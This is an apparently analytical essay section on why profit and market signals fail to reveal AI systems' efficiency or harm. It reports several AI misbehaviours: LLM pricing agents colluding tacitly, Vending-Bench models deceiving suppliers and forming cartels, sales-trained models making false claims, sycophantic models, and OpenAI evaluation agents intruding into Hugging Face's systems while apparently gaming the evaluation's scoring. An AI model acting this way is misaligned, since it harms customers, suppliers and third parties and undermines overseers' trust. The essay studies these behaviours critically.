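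Random assignment doesn't prevent the two groups from affecting each other. At the company that He and colleagues studied, someone who didn't use AI could spend more time reviewing code from colleagues who did. If this reduced that person's own output, the comparison would overstate the gain from AI. Assigning whole teams or warehouses helps if they share little work.

The J-curve makes it hard to decide how long a trial should last. If the remaining 20 warehouses get the system after six months, the company will have no warehouses without it to use for comparison. In the earlier example, the system would have lost $60,000 per warehouse in those six months and gained nothing, so the company would reject a system that was about to become profitable. A two-year trial would show the gain, but the developer might have replaced the software by then.

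Large firms have an advantage in measuring this, as Lewis and Rao expected for advertising. A chain with 320 warehouses can detect a two-point difference that a manager with one warehouse cannot, and it has no obligation to publish what it finds. But even a trial with enough sites measures the firm's gain, including any that came from market power or from misleading customers.

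## When a profitable machine is not an efficient one

A firm could measure each machine's profit without error and still choose the wrong machine, because a profit figure doesn't show how the profit was made. Profit rises when a machine does the same work with fewer resources, but also when it gets customers to pay more, gets suppliers to accept less, or sells people something that doesn't serve them.

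### What markets select for

Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied American factories that made simple products such as concrete, white bread, cardboard boxes and ice. They had data on quantities as well as revenue, so they could measure a plant's output per unit of input separately from its prices. Most earlier research had only revenue data, which mix the two.

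Plants that made more goods from the same inputs charged lower prices, while plants that earned more revenue from the same inputs charged higher ones. New plants also charged less than established ones, so revenue figures understated how efficient they were. Efficient plants were more likely to survive, but differences in demand affected survival more. The market selected for profitability, which depends only partly on productivity.

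A concrete plant near many building sites can charge more because it saves its customers time, and it should earn more profit for that. But its price can also be high because customers have nowhere else to go.

Large productivity gaps persist despite market selection. Syverson (2011) reports in *What Determines Productivity?* that, in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th. Some of that gap comes from how productivity is measured, since most such figures use revenue and miss differences in the quality of inputs. Even so, a firm with a mediocre machine can evidently last for years if its customers keep paying.

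A careful analyst comparing the two warehouses' accounts would try to remove the effect of any price difference. A price difference is harder to deal with when the machine causes it, because the higher price is then part of the machine's contribution to profit.

### A machine that raises prices against one that cuts costs

Suppose a warehouse handles 10,000 orders a month, charging $20 for each and spending $17 to fill it. It can replace its old picking system with one of two new ones. The first cuts the cost of an order by 50 cents. The second picks no better than the old system, but its software also sets the warehouse's fees. The only other warehouse in town uses similar software and follows each increase, so the fee rises to $21.50 and the warehouse loses only 500 orders a month.

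| | Old system | Cost-cutting system | Price-raising system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per order | $20.00 | $20.00 | $21.50 |
| Cost per order | $17.00 | $16.50 | $17.00 |
| Orders per month | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Monthly profit | $30,000 | $35,000 | $42,750 |
| Change for customers | | $0 | −$14,625 |
| Change for firm and customers together | | +$5,000 | −$1,875 |

Customers who stay pay an extra $14,250. The 500 lost orders cost customers another $375 if the value they placed on those orders was spread evenly between $20 and $21.50. The price-raising system therefore leaves people worse off overall, yet the manager should be willing to pay $7,750 more a month to rent it than to rent the cost-cutting one. The price-raising system would still rank first if it wasted 80 cents on every order.

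Someone who saw prices and quantities separately, as Foster and colleagues did, could tell the two systems apart. One lowered the cost of an order, and the other raised its price while orders fell. If the higher fee had paid for something customers wanted, such as same-day dispatch, orders would probably have stayed level or grown. But the manager has no reason to distinguish between the systems in this way when she decides which to rent.

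### Collusion without an agreement

The example assumes that the two warehouses' software will keep prices up together. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do this without being asked. In their simulation, two firms sell similar products for 300 rounds, and a separate copy of a language model sets each firm's price. The models are told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or retaliation. After each round, each model sees both prices and its own firm's sales and profit, and it can write notes for its next turn. The two models can't exchange messages.

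Each unit costs 1 to make. At the competitive benchmark price of about 1.47, neither firm could gain by changing its own price for a single round, and each earns 22.29 per round. A single owner of both firms would charge 1.92 and earn 33.75 per round from each. The experiment's demand formula implies that raising the price from 1.47 to 1.92 would earn the two firms a combined 23 or so more per round and cost their customers about 39.

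Fish and colleagues first ran GPT-4 with two sets of instructions, 21 times each. In the first set, they repeated that the model should not undermine profit. In the second, they mentioned that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both. Profits were close to a monopolist's with the first set, while the second led to an average price of 1.69 and an average profit of 28.6. The latest revision of the paper, from August 2026, adds a test of the first set on GPT-5.2, a model two years newer. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.19, 22 per cent above the competitive benchmark.

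When the two versions competed, the second, which mentioned lower prices, charged less and earned more than the first. So the ranking depends on which firms a buyer compares. If she compared the two firms in that market, she would choose the second version. But if she compared a market where both firms used the first version with one where both used the second, she would choose the first, because those firms earn more. A developer that supplies every firm in a town would also prefer the first version, since it could charge more rent for machines that keep each other's prices high.

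Fish and colleagues investigated why prices stayed high by replacing a model's notes in early rounds with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The next price rose on average by about 5 per cent of the monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by about as much. Plans to avoid price wars therefore explain part of the result, but the effect was small, and the replacement also erased the model's other notes.

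The simulation has only two firms, and no third firm can enter. The field evidence comes mostly from older kinds of pricing software. Hadfield and Koh point to Germany's petrol stations, where such software became available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that the software raised margins only at stations that had competitors. In local markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. One would expect this pattern if the profit came from softer competition rather than from better demand forecasts, which would also have helped stations without rivals.

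### Deception in a simulated vending business

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, has built a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. The model orders stock, sets prices, handles complaints and haggles with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest. Its score is its bank balance at the end. In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

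OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest score in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* rankings, at $15,515. The table shows four other models from 2026. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) is the source for their balances and most of the descriptions of their conduct. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* is the source for Claude Opus 5's conduct.

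| Model | Average final balance when trading alone | Reported misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented competing quotes to press suppliers |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments, as a written policy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Made up price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms |

A buyer who saw only the balances would not learn that all four models had deceived suppliers. She also couldn't tell from the ranking how much each one had lied, since Opus 5.5 made up whole price histories and still earned the least.

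The benchmark can't show whether the lies earned the money, because nobody ran the same model with and without them. Comparisons between models give mixed evidence. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. But at its highest setting, Opus 4.8 also produced about five times as much reasoning text as the previous version, which forced it to compress its memory more than twice as often. It may have earned less because it forgot more. By contrast, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), though that report relies on a post by Sam Altman, whose company sells GPT-5.5.

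The Arena also produced open cartels. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised one that raised the price of bottled water to $3. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose price-fixing in the Arena, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude, so one version's behaviour is a poor predictor of the next version's.

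Dishonesty can also undermine collusion. Opus 5 broke 11 price truces with its rivals, compared with two by OpenAI's model and one by Kimi. TechFeed reports that after abandoning an agreement with Kimi K3, Opus 5 hid this from its partner for a week while the partner's rivals undercut it. This was dishonest, but customers pay less when a cartel member cheats. Refusing refunds, however, benefits only the seller, and Opus 5 paid customers just $8.54 in refunds across its Arena games.

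All of this happened in a simulation, and a model that recognises it is in a simulation may behave differently in a real shop. TechFeed notes that only days before Andon published its results, Anthropic's tests had found that Opus 5 deceived less often than Anthropic's other recent models. Petersson of Andon Labs replied that nobody has shown that models can reliably tell a benchmark from real business.

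### When sales training produces false claims

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competing for customers makes a model more deceptive. They gave two small language models, Llama and Qwen, descriptions of electronic goods from Amazon and told them to write truthful sales pitches. Another model, playing 20 customers, chose between pairs of pitches. El and Zou then trained each model in two ways. One method taught it to imitate the winning pitches, and the other also taught it to predict the customers' comments. A separate model checked the pitches for claims that the product description didn't support.

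| Model and training | Comparisons won against the untrained model | Pitches with false claims, before | Pitches with false claims, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

In one case, a trained model described a watch cover as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The two figures come from different training methods, and the 14 per cent rise is from about 23 false pitches per thousand to 26.

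Three extra false pitches in a thousand can't explain the gain in sales. Even if each had turned a loss into a sale, they would have added only about 0.3 percentage points to Llama's share of wins, which rose by 5.9. Nearly all the extra sales must have come from something else, such as clearer writing or exaggerations too vague for the check to count. Qwen's false claims rose by more than half with one method, while its sales barely changed.

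The experiment therefore supports the worry that training for sales can increase deception as a by-product, but it gives little evidence that lying increases sales. A firm that chose the trained Llama for its sales would also get more false claims, and could not detect them from its revenue.

El and Zou also showed pairs of pitches to people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), close to the result with simulated customers. But nobody in either test bought or used the product, so they couldn't have discovered that the cover wasn't silicone.

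### Pleasing buyers against their interest

A machine can also profit by telling people what they want to hear, which AI researchers call sycophancy. Buyers may not object even when they know the machine is doing this.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people giving advice did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a model. Participants who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

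The study used real people rather than simulated customers, but it measured commercial success by their stated intentions, so it doesn't show how many would have paid for another month.

OpenAI saw something similar with ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users so much. The company later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. Before the release, some expert testers thought the new version's behaviour felt slightly off, but trial users seemed to like it, so the customer data favoured the worse model.

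*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that such errors grow as information passes from users to markets. For example, a person wants meaningful connection, but the recommendation software records engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Each step makes it harder to tell a service that people value from one they use compulsively. A person's choice doesn't show whether it came from a considered value, an impulse or an addiction.

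One objection is that somebody then has to decide which purchases count. An economist who overrules people's choices needs a standard, and Edelman and colleagues accept that preferences alone can't be that standard. They propose using values people would endorse on reflection. For the quarrels in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a simpler check would be to ask participants six months later whether the advice had helped. A company's monthly sales figures come too early to show this.

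### What happened in real shops

Pleasing customers is not always profitable. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs ran an experiment called Project Vend, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed a small shop in Anthropic's office. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, the model had to make a profit by stocking popular products, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers through the office's messaging system.

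Anthropic reported that the shop lost money over about a month. Employees talked the model into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. The eagerness to please that raised users' ratings in the chat experiments reduced profit here because the shop paid for every favour, whereas a chatbot can agree with a user at almost no expense.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models and stricter procedures for checking costs and prices largely ended the losses. A related trial, which journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* ran in their own office, went worse, according to Futurism. The AI manager of their kiosk started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. The journalists were trying to break it, so the trial is better evidence of how easily people could manipulate the model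 than of how it would handle ordinary trade.

Other results from real businesses are small in scale. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines with a little over $14,000 in total sales. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent their own businesses and compete for real profit. Eight of the businesses on its page had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. Field data on this scale can show that a model is incompetent, but not whether misconduct would be profitable for a competent one.

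### When reputation and repeat purchases help

The standard reply is that such profits don't last, because customers who feel cheated leave, competitors undercut inflated prices, and courts punish fraud and cartels. A true long-run measure of profit would include these costs, so perhaps the only problem is measuring profit too early.

A simple condition shows when repeat business is enough. Let *g* be the gain from deceiving a customer, *d* the chance that she finds out and leaves, *N* the number of future purchases she would have made and *m* the profit on each. Deception pays if

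*g* > *dNm*.

Suppose a warehouse customer will place 100 orders a month for the next two years at a profit of $3 each, so her future business is worth $7,200. A hidden overcharge of $500 is unprofitable if there is a one in ten chance that she notices and leaves, because the expected loss is $720. If the chance is one in twenty, the expected loss is $360 and the overcharge is profitable. Reviews strengthen the deterrent because one customer's discovery can drive away others.

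The experiments leave out much of this. In El and Zou's experiments, customers choose once, from text alone. In Vending-Bench, the score is the balance after a year, so suppliers' goodwill is worth nothing on the last day. Misconduct may therefore look more profitable in both settings than it would be for a firm that expects to trade for decades.

Sycophancy is different, because repeat purchases can reward it. If a flattered user doesn't notice any harm, *d* is close to zero, and if she comes back more often, *N* goes up. Reputation helped with GPT-4o because the flattery was blatant enough for users to mock it in public, but a milder version might have stayed in use.

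The check also weakens when buyers let software shop for them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers independently learn strategies that exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. The shopper never sees the offers her agent passed over, so she may not realise she has lost anything.

### When new competitors and the law help

Reputation does little against collusion, since customers may know that prices are high and still have no alternative unless another seller enters the market. In the warehouse example, a newcomer with the same costs could charge $21, win customers from both warehouses and make $4 per order. Syverson's earlier study of ready-mixed concrete, which spoils if it travels far, suggests that this kind of competition works. In areas where customers had more plants nearby, average productivity was higher and the gap between the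 best and worst plants was narrower. But a newcomer needs a site and a building, and it gains nothing from entering if its own pricing software soon raises its price to $21.50 to match the others.

Competition law covers only some of these cases. Rival firms that agree on prices break the law in most countries, and the Arena's cartels left written proposals that a prosecutor could use. Opus 5 wrote that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, before it moved towards similar schemes. The models in Fish and colleagues' experiment made no agreement and exchanged no messages. Each responded to prices that anyone could see, which is generally legal when people do it.

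The owners may not know anything is wrong. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, it answered no. They quote Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice, who said in May 2026 that a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. If courts adopt that view, firms will have to inspect their pricing software, which market-based oversight was supposed to make unnecessary.

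Penalties also have to be large to change the ranking. The price-raising system earns $12,750 a month more than the old one, or $306,000 over two years. If the chance of a successful case is one in five, the penalty must exceed $1.53 million to make the system a bad investment. Even then, the penalty arrives years after the profit and falls on the warehouse. By that time the developer has collected its rent, and other managers have seen two years of excellent results.

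## What developers' revenue, share prices and insurance premiums reveal

The developer of a warehouse system may rent it to hundreds of warehouses. Its total sales are therefore much less affected by the luck and local demand that make one warehouse's profit hard to interpret. But its results also depend on its other products, what it pays for computing power and how long investors will cover its losses.

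| Figure | What it could tell an outsider | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | What customers will pay for the developer's systems as a group | Everyone, if the developer's shares trade publicly; otherwise its investors |
| Market share | Whether customers prefer these systems to rival ones | Analysts who can estimate every developer's sales |
| Company valuation | What investors expect the developer to earn, including from systems it hasn't built yet | Everyone, daily, for a listed company; a private company's value emerges mainly at funding rounds |
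| Insurance premium | What an insurer expects to pay out for accidents | The insurer, the broker and the customer |

Only the premium has a direct connection with harm, and the public rarely sees it.

While demand for AI is rising, market share is easier to interpret than revenue, because a developer's share falls when customers prefer a rival's systems, even if the developer's sales grow. But a developer can also gain share by selling below cost, or lose it by running short of computing power.

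### What Anthropic's accounts show

Until late 2026, outsiders relied on leaks and company statements to learn about the leading AI developers' finances. In November, Anthropic became the first of these developers to list its shares. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that OpenAI doesn't plan to list before 2027.

Anthropic published its first accounts on 26 October and added third-quarter figures a week later. The figures below are unaudited and come from The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* and Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

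| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating result | $0.97 billion profit | $0.57 billion loss |
| Operating margin, as Anthropic adjusts it | 19% | 15% |
| Net loss | $66.3 billion | $23.3 billion |

Anthropic's third-quarter results could be read as evidence that its models improved over the summer or that they did not, because revenue rose by 47 per cent while the operating result turned from profit to loss. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation, which is mainly that it rented $5.0 billion of computing power at short notice and took a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. Neither item has much to do with how well the models work, and without the donation charge the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

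Price changes are also hard to interpret. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Market-based oversight relies on prices falling when an AI system performs badly, but they also fall when computing gets cheaper or a rival starts a price war. The accounts don't separate these causes.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the models for the slower growth. He writes that people disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions data retention problems with another Claude model and claims that summer is a slow season. The revenue figure is consistent with any of these explanations.

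Large customers also make the average less reliable than it looks. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 a year, but the five largest accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). One purchasing decision by one of those five could outweigh the opinions of several thousand smaller buyers.

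Revenue even includes sales that the developer regrets. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. On its first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, that would be about $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion. Until Anthropic caught these customers, an outsider judging the models by revenue would have counted their spending as evidence that the models were serving people well.

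Developers often quote annualised revenue instead, which is more recent but less stable. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), Anthropic multiplies usage fees from the past 28 days by 13 and adds monthly subscriptions times 12. If one customer spends an extra $100 million on a one-off project in those 28 days, the annualised figure rises by $1.3 billion.

### When investors pay the losses

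In Alchian's account of selection, loss-making firms disappear because they run out of money. AI developers can postpone that for years by spending investors' money. Sherwood News, citing OpenAI's finance chief, reported that the company's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. In September of that year, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI expected to burn more than $17 billion in cash in 2026. Both figures are unaudited, and OpenAI's growth since then has probably overtaken the forecast. On these figures, OpenAI expected to use up about 85 cents of investors' money in 2026 for every dollar of its 2025 annualised revenue.

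Anthropic is closer to breaking even and could cover its losses for longer. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That would cover operating losses at the third quarter's rate for more than fifty years. The company's main constraint is its spending commitments, which total about $895 billion in purchases and leases. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, slightly more than the $67.8 billion that four quarters of revenue at the latest level would bring in.

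Funding a developer's losses can be reasonable. A useful technology can lose money before it becomes profitable, as the productivity J-curve predicts, and if every loss-making developer shut down, customers would have no AI systems to choose from. But investors then decide, along with customers, which developers survive. They can keep funding a developer because they expect its next model to be profitable, even if customers are right that the current one is poor.

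### How a developer's value becomes an investor's profit

Investors' accounts can make AI look more profitable than it would if judged by customers' spending. Suppose a cloud company owns a tenth of a private developer. If new investors buy shares at a price that values the developer at $800 billion, up from $400 billion, the cloud company records a profit of $40 billion without selling any of its shares or receiving any cash.

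This follows from an American accounting rule that took effect in 2018. Lee explains in ProMarket that companies must update most shareholdings to their current value every quarter and count the change as profit or loss. Amazon's profit of $30.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 included a gain of $16.8 billion on its stake in Anthropic. The gain is before tax and the profit is after tax, so the gain made up somewhat less of the profit than the 55 per cent found by dividing one figure by the other. Over the preceding year, Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell by 95 per cent to $1.2 billion.

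Amazon also influences the value it records for its stake in Anthropic. It invests partly through credits for its own cloud service, and Anthropic's use of that service counts as Amazon's revenue. The added computing power helps Anthropic grow, which raises the value of Amazon's stake. Lee calls this circularity partial because outside investors do their own checks before setting the price of each funding round.

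A rise in a developer's value can increase its reported losses. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it might have to hand over, and accountants treat that increase as a loss. This accounted for $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026. The same rise in value can increase Amazon's profits, and both effects can occur without any change in how well Claude serves its users.

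Lee proposes that investors report such gains separately when the developer is also their customer. Going back to historical cost would be worse, because companies could then hide losses as well as gains, which was a problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Public trading should also help, since thousands of investors now set Anthropic's share price every day. But the chipmakers and cloud companies that supply it, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, still contributed $26 billion of the $107.3 billion raised in November.

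### The Hugging Face intrusion and OpenAI's revenue

In July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was running in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

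OpenAI's reported revenue kept rising. The Business Times put its annualised revenue at over $40 billion in mid-August, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September. Both figures are unaudited, and the second is especially uncertain.

The revenue figures don't show whether buyers cared about the intrusion, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have earned without it. If it cut sales by a tenth, annualised revenue would otherwise have reached about $78 billion, and $70 billion would still look like a success. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between the two reports. Customers with annual contracts may have been unable to leave by then, and the two outlets may have counted revenue differently.

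Buyers who did care could also have had good reasons to stay. The agents were taking part in a test, so a company using ChatGPT to draft letters learned little about the product it was paying for. The damage fell on Hugging Face. No single customer could have reduced the danger much by leaving, as with the shared risk in Pinter's model.

A better test would compare customers whose contracts happened to expire shortly before the disclosure with those whose contracts expired shortly after. If the two groups were otherwise alike, a lower renewal rate in the second would suggest that the disclosure reduced renewals. Only OpenAI has the records for this comparison.

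OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, attributed the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The model hadn't gone on general sale, so it had no revenue that could have fallen. Fear of losing customers may have made OpenAI take the tests more seriously, but the company learned of the problem by examining the model's behaviour.

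### Share prices after an incident

A share price can react to an incident within minutes because it depends on what investors expect the company to earn in all future years. For the same reason, it reacts to interest rates, investor sentiment and guesses about models that don't exist yet.

Anthropic's listing shows how widely valuations of a developer can vary. The Standard reports that some investors cut their valuation from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after the company gave them financial details at an event. Anthropic then sold its shares at $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that employees and others could still claim. The shares opened at $111.50 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*) and closed the first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which reduced the company's value by about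 $260 billion. Investors are unlikely to have learned anything about Claude in those few hours that would justify such a change.

Economists try to isolate the effect of one piece of news with an event study. They estimate how a share usually moves with the market and call the rest of its movement the abnormal return:

*AR* = *R* − (*α* + *βR<sub>m</sub>*).

*R* is the share's return on the day of the news and *R<sub>m</sub>* is the market's. *α* and *β* come from the share's past behaviour. If *α* is zero and *β* is 1.2, a share that falls by 6 per cent while the market falls by 1.5 per cent has an abnormal return of −4.2 per cent.

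The method has worked for security breaches, a related kind of accident. In *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (2004), Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan found that companies lost an average of 2.1 per cent of their market value within two days of announcing a breach. They could detect a loss that small because they averaged over many breaches.

A single AI incident is much harder to assess. If Anthropic's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 4 per cent on an ordinary day, a one-day fall would have to reach about 8 per cent to stand out. At the offer price, the company's existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so a fall of that size would be a loss of about $86 billion. An accident that cost shareholders $20 billion would be indistinguishable from ordinary price movements. Across 50 comparable incidents, an average fall of 1.1 per cent would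 be enough to stand out, but few developers have listed shares.

OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in July, so a share-price study of the Hugging Face intrusion would have to use the shares of OpenAI's investors. If an investor worth $2.5 trillion had a $100 billion stake in a developer, and an accident wiped out a tenth of the developer's value, the investor would lose $10 billion, or 0.4 per cent of its own value. Many large companies' shares move by more than that on a day without news.

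Raw price changes are even weaker evidence. Amazon rose by 4 per cent and Alphabet by 2.1 per cent on the day Anthropic published its third-quarter figures, according to CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Those rises include market-wide movement. Anthropic had also just revealed how much computing power it would buy from companies such as these two, so their shareholders may have been pleased by its spending rather than its models.

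Even a perfect event study measures only what shareholders expect to lose. If an accident costs other people $1 billion but the developer will never have to pay for it, a well-informed investor has no reason to sell because of it.

### Turning harm into a premium

Liability law can change that by making whoever caused the harm pay for it. Insurance then turns an uncertain future payment into a premium the firm pays every year.

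Suppose a logistics company uses AI agents that could damage other companies' computer systems. With one machine, there is a 2 per cent chance each year of an accident for which a court would make the company pay $50 million. The insurer's expected cost is

0.02 × $50 million = $1 million a year.

A safer machine that halves the chance of harm also halves the expected cost, from $1 million to $500,000 a year. If the insurer adds 30 per cent for expenses and profit, the safer machine lowers the annual premium from $1.3 million to $650,000. The company should be willing to pay up to $650,000 a year more for the safer machine, even if it doesn't care about the potential victims and can't read the software.

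The premium reflects only harm for which someone can prove a claim and recover damages. If victims win one case in four, the difference between the two premiums falls to about $160,000, even though the machines are just as dangerous. Courts have not yet settled many of these questions of proof and recovery for AI. Moran mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm, but this remains an allegation.

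*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes insurance as one of four ways for markets to govern AI, together with audits, purchasing standards and investors' checks. One example is commercial property, where owners fitted new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates after insurers raised premiums for buildings in areas prone to natural disasters. Another is cyber insurance, where insurers charge more or refuse cover if a company's security is poor.

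Insurers can price cover for a roof more easily than for an AI system, because they have long records of storm damage and can inspect the roof. An insurer needs about 2,300 firm-years of claims for each AI system to distinguish a 2 per cent annual accident rate from a 1 per cent rate, at the same standard of evidence as the earlier comparison of profit margins. If 500 firms use each system, that takes more than four and a half years, and the developer will probably have replaced the software by then. For rates of 0.2 and 0.1 per cent, the insurer needs about 23,500 firm-years for each system.

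Without enough claims data, an insurer has to test the software or question the firm about its controls. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the opacity of AI systems makes this difficult. Insurance can still be useful, because the insurer loses money if its inspectors do a bad job.

### Rare losses, capped cover and bankrupt firms

Insurers can carry large risks if accidents happen independently. With 1,000 policies like the first one above, an insurer expects about 20 claims a year, or $1 billion, and the total will usually be within a few hundred million dollars of that. If all 1,000 companies use the same AI model and a single flaw would affect them all at once, the average cost is still $1 billion a year, but it comes from a 2 per cent chance of losing $50 billion. The insurer must then either hold far more capital, and charge for it, or refuse to cover such accidents. Tomei and colleagues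 name shared models as one of the main obstacles to an AI insurance market.

Insurers usually protect themselves by capping what they will pay. For example, a disaster that would cause $5 billion of harm and has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year has an expected harm of $5 million a year. If the policy pays at most $50 million, the premium includes only $50,000 for that disaster. If the firm can lose $200 million before it goes bankrupt, that adds another $200,000 to its expected cost. The remaining $4.75 million, or 95 per cent of the expected harm, falls on the victims and affects neither the premium nor the firm's choice of AI system.

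Making developers liable would help with some of these disasters, because a company with Anthropic's reserves could pay $5 billion, but no company could compensate for a disaster that killed many people. Tomei and colleagues report that AI providers already offer customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses, to keep sales up. An indemnity gives the developer a reason to fix its software, but it also makes customers less careful about which system they choose.

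Catastrophe bonds could spread very large losses more widely. An insurer sells a bond to investors, who lose their money if a specified disaster happens and receive a high rate of interest if it doesn't. Tomei and colleagues suggest that serious AI accidents may lead to a market in such bonds. Unlike a private insurance policy, a traded bond would give outsiders a price for the risk. If investors would lose everything in the disaster and demand 3 percentage points more interest than on a safe bond, they probably think the disaster has at most about a 3 per cent chance of happening each year. However, the bond's terms have to define the disaster in advance, and they wouldn't cover an accident that didn't fit the definition.

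Tomei and colleagues express the broader argument in a formula for what an AI investment is worth to a buyer who dislikes risk:

risk-adjusted value = *E(X)* − *λσ(X)*.

The value of a system to a buyer is *E(X)* − *λσ(X)*, where *E(X)* is the expected return, *σ(X)* is its standard deviation and *λ* measures how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Suppose two picking systems each bring in an average of $30,000 a month, with standard deviations of $10,000 and $40,000. If *λ* is 0.5, the steadier one is worth $25,000 and the other only $10,000. Better information about reliability would raise the price of the steadier system without any regulation. But *E(X)* covers only private returns unless someone adds the external harm explicitly, so a system that reliably earns $30,000 while keeping the neighbours awake loses no value for the noise.

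For this reason, they don't claim that markets alone can protect the public. They want standard disclosures on matters such as an AI system's training data, intended behaviour and adversarial testing, so that insurers and investors can compare developers. Where publication would expose trade secrets or security weaknesses, an independent auditor could see the details and publish only a verdict.

### The case for compulsory accounts

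In *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) propose extending existing financial reporting rules to any company that raises very large sums, listed or not. They object that AI developers raise money on the scale of public companies while keeping their accounts private, which a 2012 American law made easier. Under their proposal, the American securities regulator would also define which AI incidents companies must report promptly, such as a systemic model failure or an important change to safety guardrails, and prosecute false claims.

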